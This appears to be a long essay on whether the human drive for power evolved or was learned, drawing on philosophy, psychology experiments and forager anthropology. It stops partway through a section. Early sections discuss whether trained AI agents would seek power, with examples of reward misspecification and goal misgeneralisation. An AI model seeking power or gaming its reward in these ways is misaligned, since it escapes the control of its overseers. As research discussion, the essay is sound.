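# Whether human evolution explains the drive for power, and whether trained machines would acquire one

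## The claim and the distinctions it depends on

Many people want power, and some keep wanting more than they have any use for. One possible explanation is human evolution. Power, in the broad sense of being able to get many different things done, helps with almost any problem, and human ancestors faced many kinds, such as finding food and water, settling quarrels, protecting children, and coping with droughts or strangers that nobody in the group had seen before. Ancestors who wanted power for its own sake would have gathered more of it, and would have had it when something unexpected happened. If they left more descendants as a result, the desire would have spread, which would explain why people want power so strongly today.

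Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) became interested in this explanation because engineers also produce capable agents through a long process of selection. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) wrote that evolution had ingrained in humans a "drive towards power itself", which makes it hard to tell to what extent people seek influence because they have reasoned about its uses.

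Whether evolution explains the human drive for power and whether training would give a machine a similar drive are separate questions. Someone can accept the explanation for humans and still doubt it for machines, because training may lack whatever made the drive useful to our ancestors. Someone who rejects it for humans, perhaps because they think people learn to love power from the societies they grow up in, can still expect machines to seek power. The abstract of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes a disagreement of this kind. Some researchers expected learning machines to have incentives to seek resources and power, while others pointed out that such machines need not have human-like instincts for it. Both could be right. In an example from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, a system that manages a company's supply chain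 might acquire resources and keep its options open because that is an effective way to do its job, without wanting power "in a human sense".

### What counts as power

Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, through resources, position or influence over others. Suppose Ruth lives in a dry village and wants to lead the group that decides how the village spends its common money and labour. As leader, she could have a well dug near her house, a road mended or a cousin's debt forgiven. She could also use the position next year for something she has not thought of yet. A shovel would help her with the well but with little else, so it counts as a tool rather than as power.

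Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats staying alive, resources, information, better thinking and open options as forms of power because each adds to what an agent can achieve. He also shows that one cannot always say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. If Ruth had to choose between leading the village and owning its largest herd, which gave her more power might depend on whether she wanted things that people do for each other or things that money buys.

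Studies of real people usually measure something narrower than power. Status is the respect that others give a person, dominance is getting one's way by force or threat, and decision rights are the formal authority to choose. Ruth could have one of these and lack the others. Her neighbours might admire her but ignore what she says about wells. So a finding that people enjoy status, or will pay to keep the right to make a decision, is not enough to show that they like power.

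### Means and ends

Ruth might want to be leader for different reasons. She might have worked out that the leader decides where the next well goes. She might have inherited a tendency to enjoy leading, as people inherit a taste for sweet food. Or she might have started out wanting wells and roads, benefited each time she led, and over the years come to value the position itself.

A person who wants to lead because she expects it to help her get something else, such as a well, has an instrumental motivation. If she wants to lead for its own sake, her motivation is intrinsic, whether she was born with it or acquired it. Writers on AI often call something wanted for its own sake a "final goal" or "terminal goal".

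If Ruth leads because she enjoys leading, she does it for its own sake. One could object that leading is then a means to enjoyment, but the enjoyment comes with the leading, and nothing further has to happen. Leading to get a well is different because it might fail to produce one. A teaching handout from UMass Boston draws this distinction using Thomas Hobbes's account of people who subdue their neighbours to forestall an attack. It classes their motive as instrumental, whereas people who subdued others because they got a kick out of it would be doing it for its own sake.

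The strength of an instrumental motive depends on more than how useful its object is. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would serve many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Likewise, Ruth may know exactly how the leadership would help her and still refuse to cheat to get it.

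That leaves three possible sources of a motive for power: reasoning, an evolved liking and a learned liking. A learned liking is a change in what Ruth wants. Experience might instead change only her beliefs, by teaching her that leaders get wells, and then her motive would still be instrumental. John Stuart Mill and the psychologist Gordon Allport both described how means can become ends in this way. A related idea comes from the study of conditioning, the process by which rewards and punishments change behaviour. The Illinois State University lecture notes *lecture 6 extrinsic and intrinsic motivation* describe cash and arcade tokens as "generalized conditioned reinforcers", things with no value of their own that people can exchange for many others. Power is like cash in this respect, so it is a good candidate for a liking that grows out of repeated benefit.

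An evolved liking for leading and a learned one may feel exactly the same, but they should differ in who has them. A learned liking should depend on a person's own history and be weak in someone who has never benefited from leading. An evolved liking should appear in some people before they have benefited from leading, although it might need a certain age or situation to appear. Either would count as a drive, meaning a standing intrinsic motivation that works without any calculation of its usefulness, but the evolutionary explanation directly predicts only the evolved one.

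### Why a trait evolved and what moves the person who has it

Biologists distinguish two kinds of explanation, either of which can follow the word "because". In *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011) say that an ultimate explanation concerns why a behaviour exists, and a proximate explanation concerns how it works. They complain that researchers who study human behaviour keep confusing the two, which are complementary. "Ruth seeks the leadership because leaders among her ancestors raised more children" is an ultimate explanation. "Ruth seeks the leadership because she enjoys being listened to" is a proximate one, and both may be true.

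Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, recommends dropping the term "ultimate cause" because some biologists use it for the history that produced a trait and others for the function the trait serves. Other critics think the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes is too sharp, since what organisms do also changes the environment that selects them. According to *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, a paper on human cooperation, both sides of that dispute still agree that one should not confuse the two kinds of explanation.

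They are easy to confuse in the case of power. If power was useful in the ancestral environment (the physical and social conditions, mostly those of foraging societies before farming, in which selection shaped human traits), selection might have produced people who like power. It might equally have produced people who are good at working out what power is for, and who seek it when they need it. Or it might have produced people who come to like whatever has repeatedly been rewarded, in which case those who grew up where leadership was rewarded would love leadership and others would not. Each design would have secured some of the benefits of power, so we can't infer which one Ruth has from the fact that power was useful to her ancestors. Anyone arguing for an evolved drive also has to explain why reasoning and learning would have worked less well.

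In a sense, evolution lies behind all of Ruth's wants. If she wants the leadership to get the well, and the well to get water, then her desire for leadership comes from thirst, which she certainly inherited. But this doesn't settle the dispute, which is over whether evolution made people want power itself or whether they come to want it through other motives, such as thirst, fear and affection.

The fact that selection rewarded something also doesn't mean that people are trying to do it. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) argues this at length. Natural selection favours designs that spread, but an organism need not aim to spread them. Its genes are fixed at conception, and past selection could not have been guided by the conditions the organism would meet afterwards. Its behaviour comes from its adaptations, which are mechanisms that past selection built. If that behaviour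 still helps it to reproduce, this is because the present happens to resemble the past in the ways those mechanisms depend on. Some of the mechanisms do seek goals, such as getting warm, but none of them need have the goal of producing as many descendants as possible.

The taste for rich food is the standard example. *Adaptation Executors*, by Yudkowsky and Grognor, points out that if taste buds responded to what is good for reproduction now, people whose diets have too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. They don't, because the taste is adapted to conditions in which calories were scarce, and it doesn't change when they are plentiful.

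In 1990, Tooby and Cosmides quoted Austin Hughes, who disagreed with them. He thought that explaining present behaviour by past advantages was a weak method, and he wanted biologists to look at what a behaviour contributes to reproduction today. The two views lead to different predictions about Ruth. Suppose leading the village has become so exhausting that she loses the chance to have a family. If people somehow track their reproductive interests, she should stop wanting office, but if she has an evolved liking for leading, she may well still want it.

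Learning complicates this picture because it is also a kind of selection. *Behavior analysis and behavioral neuroscience* divides ultimate causes into natural selection, which works over generations, and conditioning, which selects among an individual's behaviours during its lifetime. On that scheme, even Ruth's learned liking is a product of selection that took place during her own life.

### Reward, training and generalisation

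A machine-learning system contains many adjustable values, and training adjusts them until the system does better on some measure. In reinforcement learning, the system repeatedly acts, a program scores each result with a number called the reward, and the training procedure changes the values so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Nobody writes the system's goals into it, and the system need not have any notion of reward, just as an animal need not have any notion of fitness. After training, people use the system in situations that differ from those it met before. How its behaviour carries over to them is called generalisation, and training alone guarantees little about it.

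Training can go wrong at two points. Sometimes the designers reward the wrong thing. Thorstad cites an agent that was rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. In other cases the reward is right but the system still learns the wrong goal. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys also acquired the goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It is also the nearest thing in a machine to Ruth's learned liking. Keys had been a rewarded subgoal, an intermediate result that reliably led to reward, and the agent kept pursuing them when they no longer did.

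The worry is that a machine could come to seek power the way this agent sought keys. Thorstad doubts that the example extends very far, because the agent was simple, and a language model trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge can explain why hoarding keys is pointless. That is a fair point about what such a model understands, but a weaker one about what it will do, since many people can explain what is wrong with cheeseburgers and still eat them.

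Whether a machine can want anything depends largely on the theory of desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that a desire is a disposition to act. In the more careful version, wanting something means being disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. A machine could meet that condition without feeling anything. A rival theory makes desire a disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure, so a machine could want power only if it could feel.

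The careful version is needed for cases like stuttering. A woman who stutters is disposed to stutter, but it would be absurd to conclude that she wants to. Likewise, a machine that repeats the one resource-grabbing routine that worked in training may have only a habit. If it finds new ways to get resources when the old one is blocked, there is more reason to say that it wants them.

### What difference the motive makes

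An instrumental and an intrinsic motive for power can produce the same behaviour in daily life. The difference matters mainly when power stops being useful. Suppose a neighbour digs a well and lets everyone draw from it. Ruth's interest in the leadership should fade if she wanted it only for water, but not if she likes leading.

The test is hard to apply because power is useful for so many things. Ruth may keep her office after the well is dug because she now wants a road, or because she expects to want something later but cannot yet say what. Even in the second case, her motive is instrumental.

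Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, suggested that trained AI agents might come to prefer power intrinsically as well as for instrumental reasons, and that they would then seek it in ways that served no larger plan. The writer Gwern replied that he could see no difference between this and instrumental power seeking. He argued that any sensible agent keeps savings, or buys a little spare computing power to be safe, without a particular plan in mind. He added that every agent must at some level stop deliberating and act. A muscle, for example, "intrinsically desires" to fire when told to, but its movements are still instrumental. According to another commenter's paraphrase in the discussion of *Intrinsic power seeking*, Turner answered that he meant the agent as a whole, which would be seeking power without a broader plan that required it. Gwern said he did not understand the answer.

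Gwern is right that gathering power without a stated purpose proves nothing about motive, since a prudent agent would do the same. But a prudent agent keeps a reserve in proportion to the trouble it expects, and gives it up when the drawbacks of keeping it outweigh the benefits. An agent that likes power for its own sake will hold too much and give it up too late. A third commenter, who also thought the whole thing sounded instrumental, allowed for something similar, that an agent for which power had usually worked might be biased towards seeking too much of it.

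The remedy also depends on the motive. If Ruth's motive is instrumental, the villagers can dig her a well. If she likes holding office itself, they need fixed terms, and if she learned to like it, they might have prevented that by never letting one person lead for so long. Similarly, developers might keep a machine from learning to like power by not rewarding it for accumulating resources in training. But a system that can plan could still work out, as Ruth did with the well, that power would help it achieve something else.

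## Whether people want power as a means or an end: from Hobbes to laboratory experiments

Someone who can plan may seek power for a lifetime without liking it. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes defined a man's power as his present means of getting some future thing that seems good to him. These means include strength, intelligence, money, reputation and friends. If power is only a means, one might expect people to stop wanting more once they have enough for their purposes.

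Hobbes thought that all mankind had "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". His explanation was that people can't be sure of keeping what they have, including the means to live well, unless they get more. His example was kings, who have more power than anyone else and spend their efforts on making it safe, at home by laws and abroad by wars.

Suppose Ruth owns thirty goats, which is all she wants, and her neighbour has three grown sons. She couldn't stop the sons if they tried to take the goats, so she hires a herdsman who can fight. The neighbour had no plans to take the goats, but now there is a fighter next door, so he hires two of his own. Neither has become greedier, but each one's safety depends on how much power the other has, so an amount that was enough last year is too little now.

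Hobbes's main argument in *Leviathan* is that people seek power as a means, but he thought some people want it for its own sake. He wrote that the cause of seeking more power was "not always" a hope of greater pleasure or an inability to be content with moderate power, which implies that sometimes it is. He also remarked that men naturally love liberty for themselves and dominion over others, and he described people who so enjoy contemplating their own conquests that they pursue them further than their safety requires. A few such people are enough to make the rest seek more power too, because someone like Ruth, who would be content with thirty goats, has to prepare for a neighbour who wouldn't be.

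This makes it unsafe to infer, as people often do, that someone who always wants more power loves it. She may only be keeping up with people who frighten her. As with the well, we should be able to tell the two motives apart once the need for power is gone. The remedy in *Leviathan*, a sovereign strong enough to keep everybody in order, should therefore work much better on frightened people than on people who enjoy ruling.

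Pratto, Lee and colleagues (2011) defend a similar view, arguing that struggles over power recur in all societies because power is how people meet their basic needs. In their account, people notice or foresee a need and try to meet it, and what they can do depends on their surroundings and on how they deal with one another. If they are right, the fact that people everywhere seek power is weak evidence of an inborn desire for it, just as the fact that people nearly everywhere make containers is weak evidence of an instinct for making them.

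### How a means can become an end

John Stuart Mill described a different route to the same behaviour in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He was defending the claim that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, so he had to explain why some people seem to want money or virtue for its own sake. Money was his clearest case. It is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, since its whole worth lies in what it buys. Yet many people want to own money more than they want to spend it, and this desire can keep growing while their desires for the things it buys fade. Mill concluded that for such people money had become part of happiness and was no longer merely a means to it.

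People come to want money for itself through association. A child finds that money brings sweets, then clothes, and later escape from an unpleasant employer. Because money keeps arriving with things she already wants, the thought of having it eventually pleases her by itself. Mill applied this to power and fame too. He thought their strongest natural attraction was that they help people immensely in getting whatever else they want, and that the resulting association makes some people want them more than anything else.

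Mill conceded that power and fame, unlike money, seem to bring some immediate pleasure of their own, and that this pleasure at least looks natural. So his account allows for an inborn liking for power, but it doesn't use that liking to explain how strong the desire can become.

The American psychologist Gordon Allport separated adult motives from their origins more completely in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). He attacked psychologists who traced every adult interest back to a short list of instincts. He proposed that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but then continue without them, as a tree no longer feeds on the seed it came from. In one example, a sailor goes to sea to earn a living, and years later, as a rich banker, he longs for the sea. In another, a businessman who has been secure for decades works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, to carry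 on with his plans. Allport did not discuss power as a motive, but his account could also apply to a village leader who still seeks power when she has all the wells she needs.

Part of his evidence came from rats. Those that had learned a habit because they were hungry often kept performing it when they were full, and those that had learned a long route to a goal kept using it for a time after finding a short one. These results show that habits can outlast their usefulness, but not that the rats wanted to take the long route. The sailor's longing is much closer to wanting, but it is an anecdote. Another explanation for the businessman is that he might still be working for the good opinion of other businessmen.

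William McDougall, a psychologist who believed in a short list of instincts, had objected that if habits could turn into motives, the most practised habits should be the strongest motives. Yet people don't have a great urge to walk or get dressed. Allport accepted the criticism and narrowed his claim, arguing that a skill attracts people while they are still learning it, and that the interests that last a lifetime, such as art, science and love, are the ones nobody can finish. Power probably belongs with these, because there is always another rival to beat or a larger community to rule.

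Simple association and functional autonomy lead to different predictions about what happens when power stops bringing rewards. If Ruth likes leading only because it has come with wells and roads, her liking should weaken after enough years without reward, just as a dog stops salivating at a bell that no longer comes with food. On Allport's view, her liking may last for the rest of her life without any further reward. He thought much of human motivation was like this.

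Both accounts assume some inborn wants, such as hunger, and an ability to become attached to whatever has helped satisfy them, but neither requires an evolved drive for power. People can become attached in this way to the sea, a violin or a bank balance as well as to power, and programmers have since built simulated agents that come to value a means in a similar way. The love of money is good evidence that learning is enough to produce such an attachment. Coins are less than three thousand years old, and for much of that time most people handled few of them, so natural selection has had little opportunity to produce a taste for money in particular.

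A defender of the evolutionary explanation can reply that money appeals to an older liking, either for resources or for the respect that wealth brings. That may be so, but they then need evidence of the older liking other than people's love of money and power, which learning would also produce.

### Measuring how much people want power

In 1938 Bertrand Russell suggested how to tell the two motives apart, in a passage that *Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) quotes at length. A man who wants power as an end chooses his objectives by whether he can achieve them. One politician enters public life to see certain measures enacted, while another adopts whatever programme seems most likely to bring him success. By this test, Ruth wants power as an end if she would give up the well to stay leader. The test is useful, but a politician who changes programmes may be after the salary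 or the applause rather than the power.

Psychologists began by measuring the strength of the desire for power. David McClelland of Harvard distrusted what people say about their own motives and preferred to study the stories they make up. He and David Winter, whose book *The Power Motive* came out in 1973, showed people ambiguous pictures and gave them a few minutes to write a story about each. Coders then counted the passages in which a character tries to control or persuade someone, gives help that nobody asked for, or worries about his reputation.

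To decide what to count, researchers compared ordinary stories with stories by people who had power on their minds. In the 1950s Joseph Veroff used student candidates who were waiting for election results. Winter later used students who had just watched a film of President Kennedy's inauguration.

People differ a great deal on this measure, from those who fill every story with struggles for influence to those who hardly mention them. Winter also found that high scorers were more likely to hold office in student organisations and to go into occupations such as teaching and business management. But the scores have no natural unit, so a researcher can say that Ruth scores higher than most of her neighbours, but not that she wants power twice as much. The scores also correlate only weakly with those from questionnaires in which people directly report their wish for power. Later psychologists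 have divided the motive into separate wishes for dominance, prestige and leadership.

These scores don't separate means from ends. Ruth might write about a fight over the leadership because she loves leading, or because she has spent ten years trying to get a well. Gomez-Martinez and Herz see the same problem in surveys, where people's answers usually express both motives at once. A high score doesn't establish an inborn drive either. McClelland himself thought that people learn their motives, building on a few natural pleasures, including the pleasure of having an impact. This is close to Mill's reservation, and much weaker than the claim that people have an instinct for power.

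There is more evidence about status. In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (2015), Cameron Anderson, John Angus Hildreth and Laura Howland reviewed several decades of research on it. They took status to include respect, admiration and voluntary deference. To count as fundamental, a desire had to affect people's lasting well-being and health, prompt a wide range of behaviour, appear in different cultures and kinds of people, and not be a by-product of another motive. They concluded that the desire for status met these conditions. For example, people who lack the respect of others tend to be less happy and healthy, and people in very different societies compete for it.

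The condition about by-products is the hardest to establish. Respect brings friends, partners and help in trouble almost everywhere, so people almost everywhere could learn to want it. Even a basic desire for respect can conflict with a desire for power, since a man who gives away his fortune may gain a great deal of respect by giving up most of his power.

### What people will pay to keep a decision

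Economists tried to make progress on this question by measuring how much money people would give up for power. If someone gives up money to keep a position that brings her no other benefit, she must place some value on the position itself. But it is hard to be sure that there are no other benefits.

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2012), in *The Lure of Authority*, had people play in pairs. One player, the principal, had the right to choose a project for the pair and could keep this right or hand it to the other player. Both then decided how much effort to put in. Principals often kept the right even when they would have gained by handing it over. Players with authority also put in more effort than was worthwhile, while many subordinates put in too little, although effort would have earned them money.

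This is suggestive, but a principal could have kept the decision for other reasons. She might have overestimated her own ability, distrusted her partner, or expected to be especially annoyed if her partner chose badly. Bartling, Fehr and Herz found a way to deal with most of these in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014).

In their experiment, the principal stated the least effort her partner would have to make for her to give up the decision. At that level, keeping the decision and giving it up should be equally good to her. Each option amounted to a lottery with set chances of set payments to both players. In another part of the experiment, she valued the same two lotteries with no decision attached. Suppose she valued the lottery that had come with control at 100 points and the other at 115. She had treated them as equally good when the first came with control, so control must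 have been worth 15 points to her. Her attitude to risk and her concern for the other player's earnings can't explain the gap, because both lotteries carried the same risks and payments as before.

A large majority of the subjects valued the right to decide for more than the benefits it brought them. Researchers have since used the method on 210 people, some deciding alone and others in teams. On average, the two groups placed the same intrinsic value on decision rights.

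It is less clear what these people valued. The right to decide lets Ruth make a choice, which she may enjoy. It also lets her settle what happens to somebody else and stops somebody else from settling what happens to her. In *Decision Rights*, Neri and Rommeswinkel designed an experiment to measure these attractions separately, as freedom, power and interference, and found that dislike of interference explained people's behaviour best. Most participants wanted to decide because they didn't want others interfering in their affairs, not because they enjoyed choosing or having power over anyone. The abstract of an earlier version, *Freedom, Power and Interference*, more cautiously reports only that dislike of interference was a stronger influence than the other two, which leaves room for some liking for power.

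Other experiments also found that people will give up money to keep control. David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler (2014) asked people to bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. If participants had cared only about money, their beliefs about their own and their partners' chances would have led them to bet on themselves 56 per cent of the time. They did so 65 per cent of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 per cent of expected earnings to stay in control. But the proportion of people who care about control for its own sake may depend heavily on the situation. Lübbecke and Schnedler (2019), in *Don’t Patronize Me! An Experiment on Preferences for Authorship*, found that only a fifth of their subjects rejected interference for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

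### Paying for power over strangers

To find out whether people also like power over others, an experimenter has to remove the player's personal stake in the outcome. Pikulina and Tergiman developed the Power Game for this purpose in *Preferences for Power* (2020). A player could accept a lower payment in exchange for more say over what a stranger received, which could be anything from nothing to $16.30. Her decision about the stranger had no effect on her own earnings. The experimenters varied the fee for this power from round to round to estimate how much she would give up. Every player made these decisions, but a random draw settled whose decision counted in each pair. The players never learned the result, so they couldn't expect gratitude or enjoy being seen to be in charge.

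A substantial fraction of players accepted lower payments for this power. According to the published version, neither mistakes, confusion, nor the players' views about how much a stranger ought to get could explain this. People valued power more when they determined the other person's outcome directly. Its value to them also depended on how much discretion they had and on the relationship between the people involved.

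The most troublesome alternative explanation is that people have views about what strangers ought to get. If Ruth thinks a stranger deserves $16.30 and fears he will get less, she has an instrumental reason to pay for the right to decide. Pikulina and Tergiman had to allow for this motive separately, whereas Gomez-Martinez and Herz tried to remove it in advance.

Each of their participants made ten choices between two ways of paying a pair of strangers. One option gave both strangers 2,000 points. The other gave 3,000 points to one stranger and a varying amount to the second. A program raised or lowered that amount after each answer until it found the level at which the participant no longer cared which option the strangers got. One participant, for example, might consider 2,000 points each just as good as 3,000 for one stranger and 1,500 for the other. The participant's own pay was the same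 in every case.

She then faced these two equally good options again, with two new strangers, and could either pick one herself or let another participant pick. In some rounds she had to pay to choose, and in others she received a bonus for choosing. Somebody who wants power only for its results should pay nothing to choose, because she doesn't mind which result she gets.

The researchers recruited 1,800 people online, 300 each from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Poland, Portugal and Mexico, and found a point of indifference for 1,514 of them. Of these, 41.4 per cent would pay to make the choice, 39.8 per cent would pay nothing, and 18.8 per cent would pay to avoid it. Those who would pay to choose gave up 163.5 points on average, or 8.2 per cent of the 2,000 points they had for that part of the experiment. At 1,200 points to the pound, this is less than 14 pence. The average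 over all participants was 49.9 points, or about 4 pence.

With sums this small, careless answers could distort the results considerably, but they should make about as many people seem to dislike power as to like it. In fact, 285 people seemed to dislike it and 627 seemed to like it. Even if all 285 apparent dislikes and an equal number of apparent likings were mistakes, that would leave 342 people who liked power, more than a fifth of the sample. The result also held among the 1,005 people who had been perfectly consistent in the earlier task. Their average was slightly lower, at 43.9 points, and 45.5 per cent of them would pay nothing.

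A harder problem is that someone who pays a few pence to choose for two strangers might like having power over them, or might just prefer choosing to watching. The task rules out a wish to control one's own earnings, but not a general liking for making choices. Players in the Power Game valued power more when they directly determined other people's outcomes, which is some evidence that they wanted power over others and not just a choice to make.

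Gomez-Martinez and Herz also found that participants who would pay for the choice gave less weight to equality, thought better of army rule and of strong leaders who ignore parliaments and elections, and were more in favour of some groups dominating others. It is hard to see why people who merely dislike sitting idle would think better of army rule. Careless participants might produce such a link, since random answers would raise the average approval of something that most people strongly reject, but the link to army rule also appeared among the fully consistent participants.

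### Other people's lives or one's own

Joris Lammers and colleagues (2016) studied why people want positions of power. Such a position can bring influence over other people or autonomy, meaning freedom from other people's influence. In nine studies across Europe, the United States and India, people who experienced power as autonomy wanted more of it, while experiencing it as influence made no difference. Gaining autonomy also satisfied people's desire for power, but gaining influence did not. If Ruth is like them, she wants to lead the village mainly so that nobody else can decide what happens to her field, and the villagers could satisfy her by leaving her field alone.

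This finding is compatible with the experiments with strangers, though it seems to contradict them. Gomez-Martinez and Herz had removed autonomy from the situation, so people could pay only for influence over strangers, and about two fifths paid a little for it. The people whom Lammers and colleagues studied could want power for either reason, so a much stronger wish for autonomy could easily have hidden a small liking for influence. Neri and Rommeswinkel measured both motives in a single experiment and also found that the wish to keep others from interfering was stronger.

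The evidence best supports the view that most people value control over their own lives beyond what it earns them, and that a large minority also have a weaker liking for deciding what happens to others. It is uncertain how weak this liking is. Gomez-Martinez and Herz call their study a proof of concept and say it can't compare the strength of intrinsic and instrumental motives. A private choice between two payments to anonymous people is also a poor substitute for being a village leader, whom people consult every day and stand up to greet. Real power might be far more enjoyable than the laboratory kind, or people who will pay 14 pence for power might not pay a month's wages for it.

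The average may also mislead, because Ruth's village needs only one leader and the people who compete for the position are probably not typical. If even one villager in fifty loves ruling, that person will probably compete, and the others may then have to seek power in self-defence, as Hobbes thought.

Autonomy and influence are both power in the broad sense, so evidence that people value autonomy for its own sake supports an intrinsic motive for one part of power, but we can infer little from it about a wish to dominate. The evidence also doesn't show how the motive arose. For example, a woman who has seen other people mismanage her affairs has good reason to keep decisions in her own hands, and she may keep doing so out of habit in an experiment where it gains her nothing.

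### Why the price of power does not reveal its origin

That habit is a problem for all these experiments. Economists call a motive intrinsic if it remains after they remove every benefit that power brings within the experiment, but they can't remove the effects of years in which power brought benefits outside it. Someone born liking power would pay the 14 pence, and so would someone who had learned to like it in the way Mill described. Even someone who has no liking for power might pay, if she follows a rule of never letting others decide for her and doesn't stop to ask whether the rule applies here.

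Gomez-Martinez and Herz found that the average liking for power was positive in all six countries, as one would expect if it were part of human nature. But the average in Mexico was more than three times that in the United States, which suggests that upbringing or circumstances matter a good deal. Neither finding settles whether the liking is part of human nature, because an evolved liking can vary with circumstances, and people in all six countries have had the chance to learn that power is useful.

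Their results for age fit a little better with the idea that people learn to like power through long experience of its benefits. Willingness to pay for power rose by about 1.3 points with each year of age, so a fifty-year-old would pay roughly 40 points more than a twenty-year-old with the same income, education and regard for equality. This is a large difference, since the average was about 50 points. However, the study compared people of different ages at one time, so the older participants may belong to a generation that always cared more about power. An evolved liking for power could also develop late.

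Men and women, on the other hand, did not differ. This counts slightly against any evolutionary account in which power increased men's reproduction more than women's, since we would then expect men to like power more. But such a narrow measure, with stakes of a few pence, could easily miss a difference that exists in the pursuit of high office.

More experiments of the same kind would give better estimates of how much adults like power, but they would not solve this problem, because the adults who take part in delegation games have had at least eighteen years to learn that having a say benefits them. Testing the learned explanation would require people who differ only in how much power has benefited them, or children too young to have gained much from it.

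## Whether seeking power paid in ancestral societies

Experiments on adults can't separate an inherited liking for power from a learned one, so the claim that people inherit it needs evidence about the past. Natural selection could have strengthened the desire for power only if some people wanted power more than others partly because of their genes, those who wanted it more left more surviving children because of that desire, and this went on for long enough.

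Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a trait that comes from differences in their genes. If Ruth is more ambitious than her neighbour only because her mother praised her for giving orders, she could have ten children without passing on any genes for ambition that her neighbour lacks. But low heritability today wouldn't refute the evolutionary explanation. Hands evolved, yet the heritability of the number of hands is close to zero, because almost everyone has genes for two and most people with fewer have lost one in an accident. Selection tends to remove the genetic differences it acts on, so a drive that everybody inherited might also show little heritability.

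The extra children must also come from wanting power, not from something that goes with it. If healthy men both lead their groups and have large families, selection may favour health and leave ambition unchanged. And the benefit has to be in descendants, because a leader who is rich and happy but childless passes on none of his ambition through his genes.

Researchers can't measure the ambitions of people who died fifty thousand years ago, so they have studied recent foragers, other primates, and the remains of ancient camps and graves.

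### Foragers who stop one another from ruling

Many foragers have no rulers, and scholars used to explain this mainly as an unintended result of ecological or social conditions. Boehm (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, argued that people in such societies deliberately keep themselves equal by acting together to stop anyone from ruling them. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy because the weak jointly dominate the strong.

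In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), Christopher Boehm described how hunter-gatherers stop any one member from dominating the group. One of his best examples is the !Kung of the Kalahari Desert, whom the anthropologist Richard Lee studied. A !Kung hunter who has killed a large animal should come home, sit down in silence and, when somebody asks, say that he saw nothing much, maybe just a tiny one. The others then go to fetch the meat and complain loudly that he has made them come all this way for a pile of bones. A healer told Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat begins to think of himself as a chief and of everyone else as his servants, and that such pride will one day make him kill somebody. The !Kung also credit the kill to the owner of the first arrow that hit the animal, and he gets the job of sharing out the meat. Because hunters often trade arrows, the owner may not have been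 on the hunt.

Teasing isn't always enough to stop someone from trying to dominate a group. When a Hadza man in Tanzania tried to persuade others to work for him, they made it clear that he amused them. If an Arapaho chief lost his people's respect, they let him keep his title but ignored him whenever he tried to assert himself. Geronimo's Apache followers left him when his plans became almost suicidal. The Aranda of Australia sent an older man away for several weeks because he had tried to take over other people's ritual rights, and the Netsilik of the Canadian Arctic executed a shaman who had begun to dominate them. Groups often had one of the offender's own relatives carry out an execution, so that nobody would have to avenge him.

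Boehm had covered perhaps half of the English and French literature on foragers, favouring the better studies. He went through scores of studies to find a few dozen usable reports, which he conceded were too few for statistical sampling. The reports show that foragers on several continents punished people who tried to dominate them, and that foragers on three continents sometimes killed such people. But we can't tell from them how often a domineering man went unpunished. One shaman in Greenland went unpunished although he killed repeatedly, and his neighbours treated him with great respect. The reports may also understate the punishments, because anthropologists usually stayed for only a year or two and colonial governments discouraged executions.

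These punishments are evidence both for and against an evolved drive for power. People would hardly need such elaborate precautions if none of them wanted to dominate, and would-be bullies seem unlikely to have learned their ambition from neighbours who all disapproved of it. But a man whose neighbours deserted or killed him probably had fewer children as a result. If humans lived like this for thousands of generations, as Boehm believed, selection should have weakened the desire to dominate.

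### Dominance and prestige

The !Kung mock boasters, but they still respect good hunters. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, proposed an explanation for such respect. Humans learn many of their skills from other people, so selection favoured learners who could pick out the most successful person and copy him. Copying a difficult skill requires spending a long time close to an expert, who has no particular reason to put up with beginners. Learners therefore evolved a tendency to flatter and please the people they wanted to learn from. Prestige is this deference, which people give freely, whereas they submit to a dominant person because he can hurt them.

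Suppose one of Ruth's ancestors made the best fish traps on the river. Her neighbours might have brought her food and minded her children so they could sit beside her while she worked. She would have benefited without threatening anybody, so a desire for prestige, which isn't the same as power, could have been an advantage even in a band that killed its bullies.

Dominance and prestige can bring different benefits even within one society. The Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon hunt, fish and grow crops. According to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, Tsimane men who could win physical confrontations had more children within marriage than other men of their age. So did prestigious men, who also had the advantage that fewer of their children died. Both groups had more extramarital affairs.

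### Whether high-status men had more children

*Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 statistical results from 46 studies to test whether higher-status men generally had greater reproductive success. It covered only nonindustrial societies because contraception and modern medicine would obscure the relationship. The studies measured status by a man's political influence, wealth, hunting skill, or strength and size, and reproductive success by counts such as wives, births, child deaths and surviving children.

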